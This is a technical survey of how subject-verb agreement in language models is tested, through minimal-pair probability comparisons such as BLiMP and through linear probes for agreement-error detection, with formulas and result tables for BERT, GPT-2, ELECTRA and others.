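When *glimmers* is split into the tokens *glimmer* and *s*, the verb-only score can never favour the singular, whatever the subject is, because the probability of the token *glimmer* already includes that of every word beginning with it. In an autoregressive model, the whole-sentence score fixes this by including the token after the verb. For *The key to the cabinets glimmers in the dark*, the plural's score includes the probability of *in* directly after *glimmer*, while the singular's includes the probability of *s* after *glimmer* and then of *in* after *glimmers*.

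BERT can't use that repair because it doesn't model the joint probability of several blanks, so Goldberg discarded every pair in which either verb form was more than one token. This removed the 23,368 pairs with *swims* or *admires* from the 152,300 Marvin and Linzen pairs in the test, which covered agreement and pronouns like *himself*. Leaving out rare verbs like these makes a model look better at agreement than it is. In the simplest sentences, the LSTM that Marvin and Linzen trained always chose correctly between *is* and *are*, but it chose correctly between *swim* and *swims* only 60% of the time.

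### Testing more than one verb

Even where the vocabulary causes no trouble, testing a template with three or four hand-picked verbs gives little evidence about the thousands of others. *Does BERT agree?* (2019), an early alternative, compared an average of 1,468 candidate words per sentence, where Goldberg had compared two. In *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2021), Newman, Ang and colleagues argued that researchers were confusing whether a model can conjugate any verb correctly in a given context with whether the verbs it would actually produce there are correct.

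Their example has two verbs after *The keys to the cabinet*. Let the model give *are* a probability of 0.60, *is* 0.10, *exist* 0.10 and *exists* 0.20 (these exact figures are made up to fit their totals). A test that uses only *to be* gives a perfect score. To measure whether the model can conjugate verbs in general, Newman and colleagues take a large set of verbs $\mathcal{L}$ and count how often the right form wins:

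$$\text{EW} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|} \sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} \mathbb{1}\left[P(\ell_+ \mid c) > P(\ell_- \mid c)\right]$$

EW stands for equally weighted. Here it is 0.5, since *exists* beats *exist*. To measure what the model is likely to write, they add up probabilities, which gives the model-weighted score:

$$\text{MW} = \frac{\sum_{\ell} P(\ell_+ \mid c)}{\sum_{\ell} \left[P(\ell_+ \mid c) + P(\ell_- \mid c)\right]}$$

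In the example this is 0.7, the chance that a verb drawn from the model is correctly conjugated.

The test used only verbs whose singular and plural forms were both single tokens, which left 1,265 of 3,562 English verbs for GPT-2. When a phrase like *to the cabinets* separated subject and verb, the largest GPT-2 scored 96% with the templates' own verbs, but only 76% with all verbs counted equally. It scored 84% when verbs were weighted by the probability the model gave them. The drop comes largely from verbs that have low probability in the context. For sentences with an object relative clause (*the farmer that the parents love swims*), BERT scored over 94% on the verbs in the top 90% of its probability and under 80% on those in the bottom 0.001%.

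Hand-picked verbs can also make a model look worse than it is. For *The senators that the skater ___ are young*, the templates use *like*, *hate* and *love*, and BERT prefers the incorrect *like* to *likes*. But the verbs it assigns the highest probability are *meet*, *encounter*, *see* and *face*, and it conjugates all four correctly.

Some of the errors with rare verbs may not be agreement errors. After *The officer*, an autoregressive model may give *experience* a high probability as a noun, as in *The officer experience is overwhelming*. Newman and colleagues note that this can't happen when a phrase or clause comes between the subject and the verb, which is another reason to rely on such sentences.

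### Reporting by construction and attractor

A single average over all pairs hides most of what the test can show. The table gives paired accuracy, in percent, on Marvin and Linzen's agreement templates. Human participants saw both sentences on a screen and picked the more acceptable one.

| Construction | LSTM (Marvin and Linzen) | People (Marvin and Linzen) | BERT Base (Goldberg) | GPT-2 XL (Newman and colleagues) |
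|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The author laughs* | 94 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| *The bankers knew the officer smiles* | 99 | 93 | 83 | 89 |
| *The farmer near the parents smiles* | 57 | 85 | 85 | 96 |
| *The officers that love the skater smile* | 56 | 88 | 84 | 97 |
| *The farmer that the parents love swims* (verb *swims*) | 50 | 85 | 89 | 99 |
| *The farmer that the parents love swims* (verb *love*) | 84 | 78 | 95 | 98 |

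The columns aren't strictly comparable, because Goldberg and Newman et al. each dropped some pairs and BERT was also given the words after the verb. Still, the LSTM clearly did well when the subject and verb were adjacent and was close to guessing when other material came between them. People made mistakes on the same sentences, but far fewer.

Even a single row can mislead. The LSTM's 50% across an object relative clause looks like guessing, but Marvin and Linzen split it by number:

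| Subject | Noun in the relative clause | LSTM | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| singular | singular | 83 | 96 |
| singular | plural | 51 | 90 |
| plural | singular | 18 | 77 |
| plural | plural | 50 | 80 |

When the subject was plural and the attractor was singular, the model chose the wrong verb more than four times out of five. Both the attractor and the model's bias towards singular verbs favoured the wrong form. Young children also default to singular verbs.

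Results should be reported separately for each number of attractors, with the number of sentences behind each figure. On Linzen and colleagues' natural sentences, BERT Base scored 97% with one attractor and 97% with four, where the accuracy of older language models had dropped sharply. Goldberg also used a set in which Gulordava and colleagues had replaced the content words with random ones of the same type, so that meaning could not help. BERT scored 84% on the 311 pairs without an attractor, 81% on the 63 pairs with one and 89% on those with two. The last figure is eight correct out of nine pairs, which is too few to conclude that a second attractor helps.

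### Where scores stand

Marvin and Linzen's templates were briefly the standard set for testing agreement. A year later, BLiMP extended the method to English grammar more broadly, with 67 templates of 1,000 pairs each, grouped into twelve phenomena. Six of the templates test subject-verb agreement. GPT-2 got 81.5% of all the pairs right, compared with 88.6% for individual people. On agreement, it scored 89.0%, close to their 90.9%, but its accuracy fell by 22 points when the verb's subject came with an attractor.

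In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) tested seven recent, much larger models on BLiMP. All were open base models, meaning they had no further training on instructions, and came from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 4 and Mistral families. Using whole-sentence probabilities, they scored between 78.4% and 81.9%, no better than GPT-2 in 2019. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored half a point higher than the 8-billion-parameter one.

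Most of this plateau seems to come from how the pairs are scored. White and Arase wrote new pairs for all 67 templates and scored them in two ways: by comparing sentence probabilities, and by asking the model whether each sentence is grammatical and checking which one made *Yes* more probable. On agreement pairs with common words, average accuracy was 83% with sentence probabilities and 92% with the question. A milder change was to put "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable" before both sentences and compare probabilities as usual. On the original BLiMP, an attractor in a relative clause lowered the typical model's accuracy by 22 points without that line and by 4 with it.

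Instruction training makes plain sentence probabilities even less useful. The instruction-tuned Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters got 58.9% of the new pairs right when judged by probability and 88.3% when judged by the question. A preference test on a chat model can therefore badly understate its knowledge of grammar. A researcher using plain probabilities should run the base version.

For agreement, the main successor is *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025), which tests number, person and gender with 128,321 pairs in 101 languages. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) calls the test fairly simple, noting that small models with 125 million parameters average 95.8% on it in European languages.

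### What a preference shows

High accuracy on pairs shows that the model gives more probability to the right form. To get from there to a claim about grammar, one needs an account of what else goes into a probability. Hu and colleagues supply one in their 2025 paper. They imagine that a writer first chooses a message $m$ and then puts it into words, either correctly ($g = 1$) or with some error ($g = 0$). The probability of a string $s$ is the total over all the ways it could have come about:

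$$P(s) = \sum_{m} \sum_{g \in \{0,1\}} P(s \mid m, g)\, P(g \mid m)\, P(m)$$

They assume that each message has exactly one grammatical wording, that errors are rare and have about the same probability $\epsilon$ for every message, and that $K$ different errors are possible at each step. A particular error then has a probability of about $\epsilon / K$, and a particular sequence of two errors has a probability of about $(\epsilon / K)^2$.

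Take a grammatical string $s$ with message $m^*$. It could also be a botched attempt at some other message, but that is usually so much less likely that it can be ignored, and $P(s) \approx P(m^*)$. An ungrammatical string $s'$ can only come from an error. Ignoring cases with two or more errors, its probability is about $\epsilon / K$ times $P(M_1)$, the total probability of the messages whose correct wording is one error away from $s'$. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives

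$$\log P(s) - \log P(s') \approx \log \frac{K}{\epsilon} + \log \frac{P(m^*)}{P(M_1)}$$

The test is meant to measure the first term, which is how much the model penalizes the error. The second term is close to zero when $m^*$ is the only likely message near $s'$. In that case the probability of the message cancels, so the result doesn't depend on whether the sentence is about something common or absurd.

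Their example combines *The* or *A* with *moon* or *moons* and *emerge* or *emerges*, which makes eight strings. Three are grammatical: *The moon emerges*, *A moon emerges* and *The moons emerge*. GPT-2 could still assign a lower probability to *The moons emerge* than to *The moon emerge*. Suppose (with made-up figures) that $K / \epsilon$ is 1,000 and that people write about the moon 5,000 times as often as about several moons. If *The moons emerge* has a probability of 1 unit, *The moon emerges* has 5,000. *The moon emerge* is one error away from both, so it has about 5,001/1,000, or 5 units.

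The faulty string is therefore five times as probable as a grammatical one, but only a thousandth as probable as its own correct version, *The moon emerges*. GPT-2's ranking of the faulty string above the first grammatical one is thus compatible with a strong penalty for agreement errors.

Hu and colleagues count seven minimal pairs among the eight strings, each made up of a grammatical string and a faulty one that differ by a single change. They include *The moons emerge* and *The moon emerge*, the pair that GPT-2 gets backwards. Their own definition should exclude this pair, because the likeliest message of *The moon emerge* concerns one moon. The same problem arises in a pair that differs only in the verb. *The moons emerges* is also one error away from *The moon emerges*, so it too gets 5 units and scores higher than *The moons emerge*. The framework excludes such cases by assuming that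 no faulty string is close to a message vastly more probable than the intended one. Agreement pairs should therefore avoid subjects that almost always occur in one number.

Hu and colleagues tested three predictions of the framework on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, using GPT-2, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and two Chinese models.

Because the two sentences in a pair share a message, their log probabilities should be correlated across pairs, and the correlation should be weaker where the meanings differ more. To estimate the difference in meaning, the test used a separate model that turns sentences into lists of numbers. The pairs were then sorted into ten groups by distance. Both predictions held, but the test is not demanding, because two sentences that share all but one word will have similar probabilities under almost any language model, including one that has learned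 no grammar.

The framework also predicts that the gap in log probability within a pair will correlate with the gap in how acceptable people find the two sentences. People had rated each sentence separately on a seven-point scale. The gaps were correlated in both languages. In English the correlation weakened as the two sentences differed more in meaning, as predicted, but in Chinese it did not clearly do so. This may be because the Chinese set had only 213 items, and Hu and colleagues also suspect that the quality of the Chinese models contributed.

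Finally, if the sentences are pooled and the pairing thrown away, probability should separate the good from the bad poorly. They measured this with the AUC, the chance that a random grammatical sentence outscores a random ungrammatical one. For none of five scoring formulas did it exceed 0.75, although the same models got about 80% of the pairs right. The best formulas were the average log probability per token and one that also subtracts each word's general frequency:

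$$\text{SLOR}(s) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[\log P(w_t \mid w_{<t}) - \log P(w_t)\right]$$

### Probability without pairs

Leivada, Günther and Dentella object to testing models on pairs of sentences, partly because people can judge a sentence without seeing its partner. The linguist Roni Katzir goes further and argues that language models don't distinguish between unlikely and ungrammatical sentences at all.

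Hu and colleagues answer by deriving the poor separation from their framework. Draw a grammatical sentence with message $m_g$ and an ungrammatical one with message $m_u$. The grammatical one has the higher probability when

$$\log P(m_g) - \log P(m_u) > -\log \frac{K}{\epsilon}$$

If message probabilities vary a lot, the left side also varies widely and often falls below the threshold. Suppose $K / \epsilon$ is again 1,000, whose natural logarithm is 6.9, and the log probabilities of messages are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. Then a model that gets every minimal pair right would rank only about 69% of random pairs correctly. Marvin and Linzen had already ruled out a cutoff in 2018.

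The argument shows that a model can separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly and still know grammar. It doesn't show that the model does know grammar, since a model without that knowledge would also separate them poorly. The evidence has to come from the pairs, where a model insensitive to the error would score 50%. The critics are still right that we can't tell from a single low probability whether the message was odd or the grammar wrong. If a model does distinguish the two, we have to look for the distinction somewhere other than in the total probability of the string.

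Hu and colleagues find it puzzling that models give many ungrammatical sentences a high probability yet almost always write grammatical ones. Part of the answer may be that a model writing text chooses between continuations of the same words. It never has to compare *The moon emerge* with a sentence about something else, so writing is closer to the paired test than to the pooled one.

### Ways the test misleads

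The framework explains why pairs of sentences with different meanings can give misleading results. *Cordelia went to the store herself* is correct and *He went to the store herself* isn't, but a model might reasonably give the second more probability because sentences about an unnamed *he* are much more common than sentences about Cordelia. Hu and colleagues think that studies with loosely matched pairs underestimate what models know, and name *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) as an example. That paper criticises BLiMP's templates for producing implausible and overly similar sentences. Implausibility should do little harm, because both sentences in a pair share it. The lack of variety is a fair criticism, because a thousand pairs from one template are far from a thousand independent tests.

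The contrast between *is* and *swims* suggests that models are less reliable on rare verbs, but frequency matters little for nouns. *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models* (Yu, Sie and colleagues, 2020) reports that noun frequency explained no more than 0.1% of the variation in performance, even though the most common nouns were more than 10,000 times as frequent as the rarest. Some nouns were consistently easier than others across different constructions and across BERT, GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They also found that models could learn the grammatical number of invented nouns such as *wug* from a few sentences. This partly answers Warstadt and colleagues, who had warned that good scores on familiar words don't prove that a model has a general concept of number.

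When White and Arase replaced common nouns, verbs and adjectives with very rare ones all at once, sentences became much less probable, but overall accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. Accuracy on agreement rose from 83% to 86% with rare words, and the gain was largest with attractors in relative clauses. In *This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has incorporated some takeovers*, the wrong verb would give the familiar sequence *sergeants have*. When the attractor is *zombis* (spelled that way), the sequence is unfamiliar and the model is less drawn to the wrong verb. So some of what looks like confusion about which noun is the subject is a preference for common word sequences, and a test set with only common words can't separate the two causes.

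Length matters little when the two sentences in a pair have equal token counts, but it matters a great deal otherwise, because every additional word lowers a sentence's total probability. Rare words also add length because the vocabulary splits them into several tokens. White and Arase's sentences stayed at about eight words while the average number of tokens rose from 9.7 to 14. The splitting didn't cause the loss of accuracy from rare words, since the loss was 2.4 points instead of 1.5 when they compared only pairs with nearly equal token counts. In 2025, Tjuatja and colleagues studied how length and frequency distort comparisons between different sentences by relating model probabilities to human ratings.

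The text before a pair can change the result even when it is identical for both sentences. *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context* (2022) describes experiments that put the same growing series of sentences in front of both members of a pair. The context $x$ adds the same amount to both totals, so it cancels, but every later word now depends on it:

$$\log P(s \mid x) - \log P(s' \mid x)$$

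Placing grammatical sentences with the same structure before the test pair raised accuracy, and placing ungrammatical ones there lowered it. Both effects grew as the context got longer. In Hu and colleagues' framework, a text full of agreement errors raises $\epsilon$, so a model that expects more errors is predicting correctly for that text. If a researcher feeds the pairs to the model one after another in a single long input, the errors in earlier pairs can affect the results for later ones. Each sentence should start from a fresh context, and any introductory line should be the same for every pair.

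## Training a probe to detect agreement errors

In a preference test, the researcher picks out the verb and offers two forms of it. Grammatical error detection, which is used in software for language learners, instead means labelling each word of a text as correct or wrong, without being told where an error might be or shown the correct version. In 2022 Davis and colleagues turned this task into a probe for subject-verb agreement. They argued that a model that robustly encodes agreement should register a wrong verb as wrong even without the correct verb for comparison. Their results depend heavily on which sentences the probe learned from and which layer it reads.

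### Labelling every word

The probe is the usual linear one, $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, applied to the hidden state of one token at a time. In *The train are a good option for long trips*, an example from the paper, the label is 1 for *are* and 0 for every other word. The probe uses the same weights for every token, so it must distinguish verbs from other words as well as wrong verbs from right ones.

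The probe takes the hidden state at the wrong verb, *are*, as input because the sentence has no error until that word appears. Goldberg's test puts a blank in place of the verb, so BERT never processes the wrong form.

Labelling words also requires choosing which word counts as the error. A writer can fix *The authors laughs* by changing the noun or the verb. Davis and colleagues used an annotation scheme that always labels the verb, and their probes never flagged a noun. They suggest that the probes may have learned to flag only verbs, or that the model stores the error differently at the two words. The training labels alone would produce this pattern, so it is weak evidence about the model. In GPT-2, the noun's hidden state couldn't encode the error anyway, because it is computed before the model processes the verb.

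When the vocabulary splits a verb into pieces, Davis and colleagues use the model's state at the last piece, which is sensible for agreement. If *glimmers* becomes *glimmer* and *s*, the verb could still be a correct plural at *glimmer*, and only the *s* shows that it is singular. Li and Kim instead average over the pieces, which mixes states from before and after the verb's number is clear.

Many researchers give the whole sentence one label and read the state at its last token, usually the full stop. This works for errors that can't be traced to a single word, such as scrambled word order. For agreement, it discards the location of the error and relies on the model to pass information about the error from the verb to the end of the sentence. Li and Kim tested probes at the full stop and at the critical word on 40 of BLiMP's 67 templates. Probes at the full stop beat chance on more combinations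 of training and test template, but where probes at the critical word succeeded, they were more accurate on average.

### Where the training errors come from

Davis and colleagues took real errors from essays, mostly by learners of English, in which annotators had marked and corrected the mistakes. They also took errors from the edit history of the English Wikipedia, identifying them from later corrections.

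In both sources they corrected every error unrelated to agreement, then kept only the sentences that still contained an error. This left 1,936 training sentences from the essays, plus 142 for deciding when to stop training. Wikipedia yielded about 233,000 sentences. They drew five random samples of 1,936 from these to match the size of the essay set and to see how much the scores varied between samples.

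Correcting the other errors matters because a learner who writes *the train are* may well make other mistakes in the same sentence, and a probe could rely on those. Every training sentence contains an agreement error, so a probe can't succeed by judging the quality of the sentence as a whole. It has to distinguish the wrong verb from the words around it.

The test sentences came from Marvin and Linzen's templates, with the wrong verb in each ungrammatical sentence labelled as an error. Half of the sentences were correct, so the probe should flag nothing in them. The model processed each sentence separately. The training sentences averaged about 25 words, while the test sentences averaged from under 5 to about 14, depending on the construction. A probe that had learned the habits of essay writers would gain little from them on these test sentences.

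Testing a probe on sentences unlike its training sentences is a stricter test, because when both sets come from the same template, the choice of words can be enough to identify the errors. He, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Probing*, trained and tested grammaticality probes within each BLiMP template, holding back a tenth of the sentences at a time. Besides GPT-2 XL, they included GloVe, a method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers whatever its context. Averaging these lists over a sentence discards the word order, yet a probe on the averages still reached an F1 above 0.9 on 26 of the 67 templates.

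### The score of a probe that flags every verb

In a sentence of 25 words with one error, a probe that never flags anything is right about 96% of the time, so plain accuracy is useless here. Davis and colleagues report F1 instead. With $TP$ for errors flagged, $FP$ for false alarms and $FN$ for errors missed,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

which is 0 for the probe that never flags anything. (Developers of error-detection software usually prefer a variant that punishes false alarms more, because wrongly telling learners that they made a mistake does harm.)

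They compare each probe with a baseline that labels every verb as an error. Suppose there are $N$ minimal pairs and each sentence has $k$ verbs. The pairs then contain $2kN$ verbs, of which $N$ are wrong. Flagging all of them catches every error and raises $(2k-1)N$ false alarms, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2N}{2N + (2k-1)N} = \frac{2}{2k+1}$$

The baseline's F1 is 0.67 for sentences with one verb, 0.40 for those with two and 0.29 for those with three. Its overall F1 is 0.43. The test set has 252,520 sentences containing 460,760 verbs, of which 126,260 are wrong. Most of the sentences have two verbs because 71% of them contain an object relative clause (*The farmer that the parents love swims*). Only 280 are as simple as *The author laughs*. An overall F1 on this set therefore mainly measures performance on sentences with relative clauses.

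A probe that recognises verbs but cannot tell which ones are wrong gets its best F1 by flagging every verb. If a share $\pi$ of the verbs are wrong and the probe flags a random share $q$ of all verbs, its F1 is about $2\pi q / (\pi + q)$, which increases with $q$. Flagging every verb in these sentences scores 0.43, so a higher score requires some information about which verbs are wrong. A lower score is harder to interpret. A probe that flagged 23% of the verbs at random would score 0.25, but a probe that ranked wrong verbs above right ones fairly well could also score badly if few of the wrong verbs got past the cutoff of 0.5. An AUC computed over the verbs would detect this weak signal, which F1 can miss.

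The baseline is also too low a bar for the question at issue. Even the one-sided probe, which reads only the subject's number and the verb's number and catches *the key are* but never *the keys is*, finds half of the errors without a false alarm. That gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}}{2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} + 0 + \tfrac{1}{2}} = 0.67$$

No other weighted sum of the two numbers does better on the whole test set. A linear probe could therefore beat the baseline by a wide margin even if the model never compared the two numbers. Only a score clearly above 0.67 is evidence that the model has combined them into a signal of mismatch.

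### Scores for the five models

Davis and colleagues probed the smaller versions of BERT and GPT-2, along with RoBERTa, ELECTRA and XLNet. RoBERTa is a version of BERT with longer, better-tuned training, and ELECTRA learned to spot replaced words. XLNet learned to predict the words of a text one at a time in random orders, so it can run either left to right or with access to the words on both sides. All five models have twelve layers, and they trained a separate probe on each. The table gives each model's best F1 on the templates, with the layer that achieved it in brackets.

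| Model | Trained on essays | Trained on Wikipedia edits |
|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA | 0.95 (9) | 0.89 (10) |
| BERT | 0.89 (12) | 0.73 (12) |
| RoBERTa | 0.80 (5) | 0.70 (5) |
| XLNet, both sides | 0.59 (6) | 0.51 (6) |
| XLNet, left to right | 0.48 (3) | 0.43 (3) |
| GPT-2 | 0.45 (6) | 0.48 (6) |
| Every verb flagged | 0.43 | 0.43 |

ELECTRA passes any reasonable threshold whichever sentences the probe was trained on, and BERT does when the probe was trained on the essays. With the Wikipedia edits, BERT's 0.73 is about two standard deviations (0.03 over the five samples) above 0.67, while RoBERTa's 0.70 is less than one standard deviation (0.04) above it. XLNet with both sides scores above the baseline, but a one-sided probe could score as high, so the result is weak evidence about whether the model marks mismatches.

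GPT-2 and the left-to-right XLNet score at or near the baseline, and even these scores may be too high. Davis and colleagues report the layer that scored highest on the test sentences themselves, and picking the best of twelve layers this way favours layers that did well by chance. For GPT-2 with the essays, the layers on either side of the best one scored 0.36 and 0.43. It is safer to choose the layer on separate data, as Wang and colleagues did.

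The full set of layers tells more than the peaks do. These are scores for probes trained on essays:

| Model | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| BERT | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| RoBERTa | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| XLNet, both sides | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
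| XLNet, left to right | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

Probes find almost nothing in the first five layers of BERT and ELECTRA, and then their scores climb steeply. This fits the results of *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022), which erased number from BERT's hidden states and measured how much worse the model became at choosing verbs. It found that number information passes from the noun to its verb between layers 3 and 8, mostly indirectly through other words in the sentence. A probe can't detect a mismatch from the verb's hidden state until the subject's number has reached it. Davis and colleagues suggest that this transfer happens earlier in RoBERTa, which would explain why its probe scores peak at layer 5.

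The training objective doesn't seem to determine where in the network the signal appears. BERT has the same curve as ELECTRA, which was trained on a different objective, but a different curve from RoBERTa, which was trained on much the same one.

### Constructions and unseen verbs

On simple sentences, every BERT and RoBERTa probe scored at least 0.90 except the BERT probe trained on Wikipedia edits. The probe trained on the essays using BERT's last layer also did well on most other constructions. RoBERTa's scores dropped when a prepositional phrase or a subject relative clause separated the subject from its verb, and when the tested verb was inside an object relative clause (*love* in *The farmer that the parents love swims*). The drop was largest for the probes trained on Wikipedia edits.

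BERT's probe scores fell considerably on five of the six main constructions when the training sentences came from Wikipedia instead of essays. RoBERTa's fell less, and on subject relative clauses its Wikipedia-trained probes scored higher than its essay-trained ones. Davis and colleagues think RoBERTa may therefore encode the errors more robustly than BERT, even though its best scores are lower.

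The paper takes the gap between training sets as a sign that models don't encode agreement errors consistently. That is one possibility, but the paper also mentions that learners' writing may be closer to the templates than edited encyclopedia prose is, in which case the gap could reflect the probes more than the models. Two probes can find different directions in the same hidden states because one training set gave a better estimate of the useful direction. To distinguish the two explanations, one could train a linear probe on the templates themselves and see how well it can do on them. If it reaches 0.95, say, and a Wikipedia probe reaches 0.73, then the model encodes the errors clearly and the Wikipedia probe's direction is slightly off.

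Davis and colleagues also tested whether the probe had only memorised particular verb forms. The templates use 13 target verbs. The forms of *to be* occur 946 times in the Wikipedia training samples, but eight of the verbs occur fewer than 30 times each. For BERT, they removed every training sentence that contained any of the twelve verbs other than *to be*, replaced them with new sentences, and tested the probe on those twelve verbs. They also repeated the experiment with training sets four and eight times as large.

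More training sentences hardly improved the scores, so 1,936 were nearly enough for BERT. Including the test verbs in the training sentences raised F1 by about 0.05 with the smallest set, and only in layers 8 to 10. It made no difference with the two larger sets. The direction that the probe finds therefore applies to verbs it was never trained on. All twelve test verbs are common, though, and Davis and colleagues expect the result to weaken for verbs that are rare in the model's own training text, where preference scores also fall.

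The probes were also specific to agreement errors. On the learners' other kinds of mistake, the BERT and ELECTRA probes had an average F1 of 0.04. If they had been detecting a general signal that something was wrong, they would presumably have flagged some of those mistakes as well.

### Why the masked models scored higher

GPT-2's left-to-right processing doesn't seem to explain its result, even though BERT processes the whole sentence at once. In all of Marvin and Linzen's agreement sentences, the subject comes before its verb. When GPT-2 computes the state at *swims* in *The farmer that the parents love swims*, it has already processed *farmer*, *parents* and the verb itself, and nothing later in the sentence would help determine whether *swims* is right. XLNet provides a direct test because it can run either left to right or with access to both sides. Access to both sides raised its best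 score by 0.11 with the essays and by 0.08 with Wikipedia, but still left it far below RoBERTa.

The models also differ in their training text. BERT and ELECTRA were trained on books and Wikipedia, and GPT-2 on web pages. But this can't explain why XLNet scored 0.59 and RoBERTa 0.80, since both were trained on the same kinds of text (books, Wikipedia and web pages).

That leaves the training objective. ELECTRA, which performed best, was trained on an objective close to the probe's own task. BERT and RoBERTa also saw some wrong words in training, though only about 1.5% of the tokens were random replacements. Davis and colleagues don't think they can rule out that this small share mattered.

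There may be a more general reason that doesn't depend on replacements. When a masked model has to restore the missing noun in *The ___ to the cabinets is on the table*, the number of *is* helps it choose *key* over *keys*. So training rewards the model for passing number from verbs to nouns as well as from nouns to verbs, and for building a state at each word that reflects how the word fits with the rest of the sentence. An autoregressive model never has to fill in a subject from its verb, so it gets no such reward. Davis and colleagues' experiments don't test this conjecture.

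Some independent evidence supports the idea that the two objectives shape the layers differently. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) compares how information about each token changes from layer to layer under several objectives. In left-to-right language models, information about the preceding text fades in the upper layers as the states become predictions of the next token. In masked models, information about the token's identity partly fades and then returns at the top layers.

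This matches the curves above, where GPT-2 and XLNet peak in the lower or middle layers and then decline, while BERT does best in the last layer. But it doesn't explain why GPT-2's peak is so low. If its middle layers still encode whether the subject and the verb are singular or plural, either they don't combine this information into a mismatch signal, or the probe trained on essays failed to find the signal, or the signal is too weak to pass the cutoff.

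These five models differ in objective, direction and training text all at once, so no comparison among them can isolate one factor. That would require training two networks of the same design on the same text, one to fill in blanks and the other to predict the next word.

Davis and colleagues conclude that language models do well on preference tests but that this ability doesn't robustly extend to detecting errors. They took the first half of that claim from other papers and didn't run a preference test on their own models and sentences. The comparison is particularly loose for GPT-2. Newman and colleagues' figure of 99% for agreement across an object relative clause is for GPT-2 XL, which is more than ten times the size of the GPT-2 that Davis and colleagues probed. That figure is also a share of pairs, where chance is 50%, while the probe's score is an F1 with a baseline that changes with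 the number of verbs. ELECTRA, the best error detector of the five models, has no preference score to compare because the form they used doesn't give probabilities to words.

### One feature or two numbers

Davis and colleagues leave open how a model that supports error detection stores the information. It might have a single feature for "this verb is wrong", or it might store the subject's number and the verb's number separately, in which case the two would still have to be compared. They lean towards separate storage because Lasri and colleagues found that BERT uses separate sets of directions for noun number and verb number.

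That finding doesn't rule out a mismatch feature, because a model can encode the two numbers separately and also encode their mismatch in later layers. A linear probe that reads only the two numbers can't score above 0.67 on these sentences, so BERT's 0.89 and ELECTRA's 0.95 suggest a signal that combines them, unless some other cue in the sentences reveals the answer. The low scores of 0.04 on other mistakes make a universal error signal unlikely, so the best guess is that these two models have a feature specific to agreement mismatch.

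The idea of two separate numbers is much more plausible for GPT-2. Its hidden state at the verb could contain both, and a linear probe would still do badly. Davis's Cambridge thesis, *On the evaluation and application of neural language models* (2023), points in this direction. It reports that the hidden states of all the error-detection models studied encode the grammatical number of nouns linearly and to a high degree, but that the models differed markedly in how well they detected errors and in how well they handled text from a new source.

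Solinsky and Pakhomov examine how autoregressive models represent number before the verb. In Pythia-70M, deleting the "plural" features from a plural subject makes the model switch to singular verbs, but deleting the matching "singular" features has much less effect. They infer that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the default, and they got similar results with Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. If so, it is better to code plural as 1 and singular as 0. The impossibility result for linear probes still holds, because this coding only shifts and rescales the values, and a linear probe's offset can absorb the shift.

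Two small experiments would narrow the question for GPT-2. The first is to probe for the subject's number at the verb, using sentences where the verb is sometimes wrong, since otherwise the verb itself gives the answer. If this probe fails, the model has dropped the subject's number by then and can't compare it with the verb's. The second is to train an error probe with a small hidden layer. If it succeeds where the linear probe fails, the state contains both numbers, but the model hasn't combined them in a form that a linear probe can read.

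### Error probes since 2022

Later studies have mostly moved from agreement errors to grammaticality in general, and from words to whole sentences. They still include agreement as one category among many.

| Study | Errors in training | State the probe reads | Test sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis and colleagues | agreement errors by learners or Wikipedia editors | every token | Marvin and Linzen's templates |
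| He and colleagues | one BLiMP template | last token | other sentences from the same template |
| Wang and colleagues | random insertions, deletions and shuffles in ordinary text | last token | BLiMP and two other collections |
| Li and Kim | examples from linguistics papers and a textbook, or one BLiMP template | critical word, last token | BLiMP, including other templates |

Wang and colleagues went furthest in training probes on errors unlike those in the test. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and corrupted them automatically, for example by inserting up to five random words or shuffling five neighbouring ones. Hardly any of the resulting errors resemble agreement errors like *the key are*. The probes still had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.86 on BLiMP's agreement sentences in six autoregressive models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

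The best layers were in the middle, such as layer 11 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 18 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B. In GPT-2 XL, He and colleagues likewise found that scores on the word-form templates, which include agreement, levelled off at around layer 16 of 48. These results fit Voita and colleagues' account of left-to-right models. Probing only the last layer, as Li and Kim do, may therefore underestimate what an autoregressive model encodes. Li and Kim say that the choice of layer can change the accuracy substantially.

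Li and Kim's probes transferred from one kind of grammatical error to others, which suggests that the models use some of the same signal for different errors. But at the critical word, probes were on average 14% more accurate when tested on the kind of error they were trained on. At the full stop, this advantage shrank to about 7%. One reading is that a model represents an agreement error at the verb partly as a distinct kind of error, and that by the end of the sentence more of what remains is a general signal of ungrammaticality.

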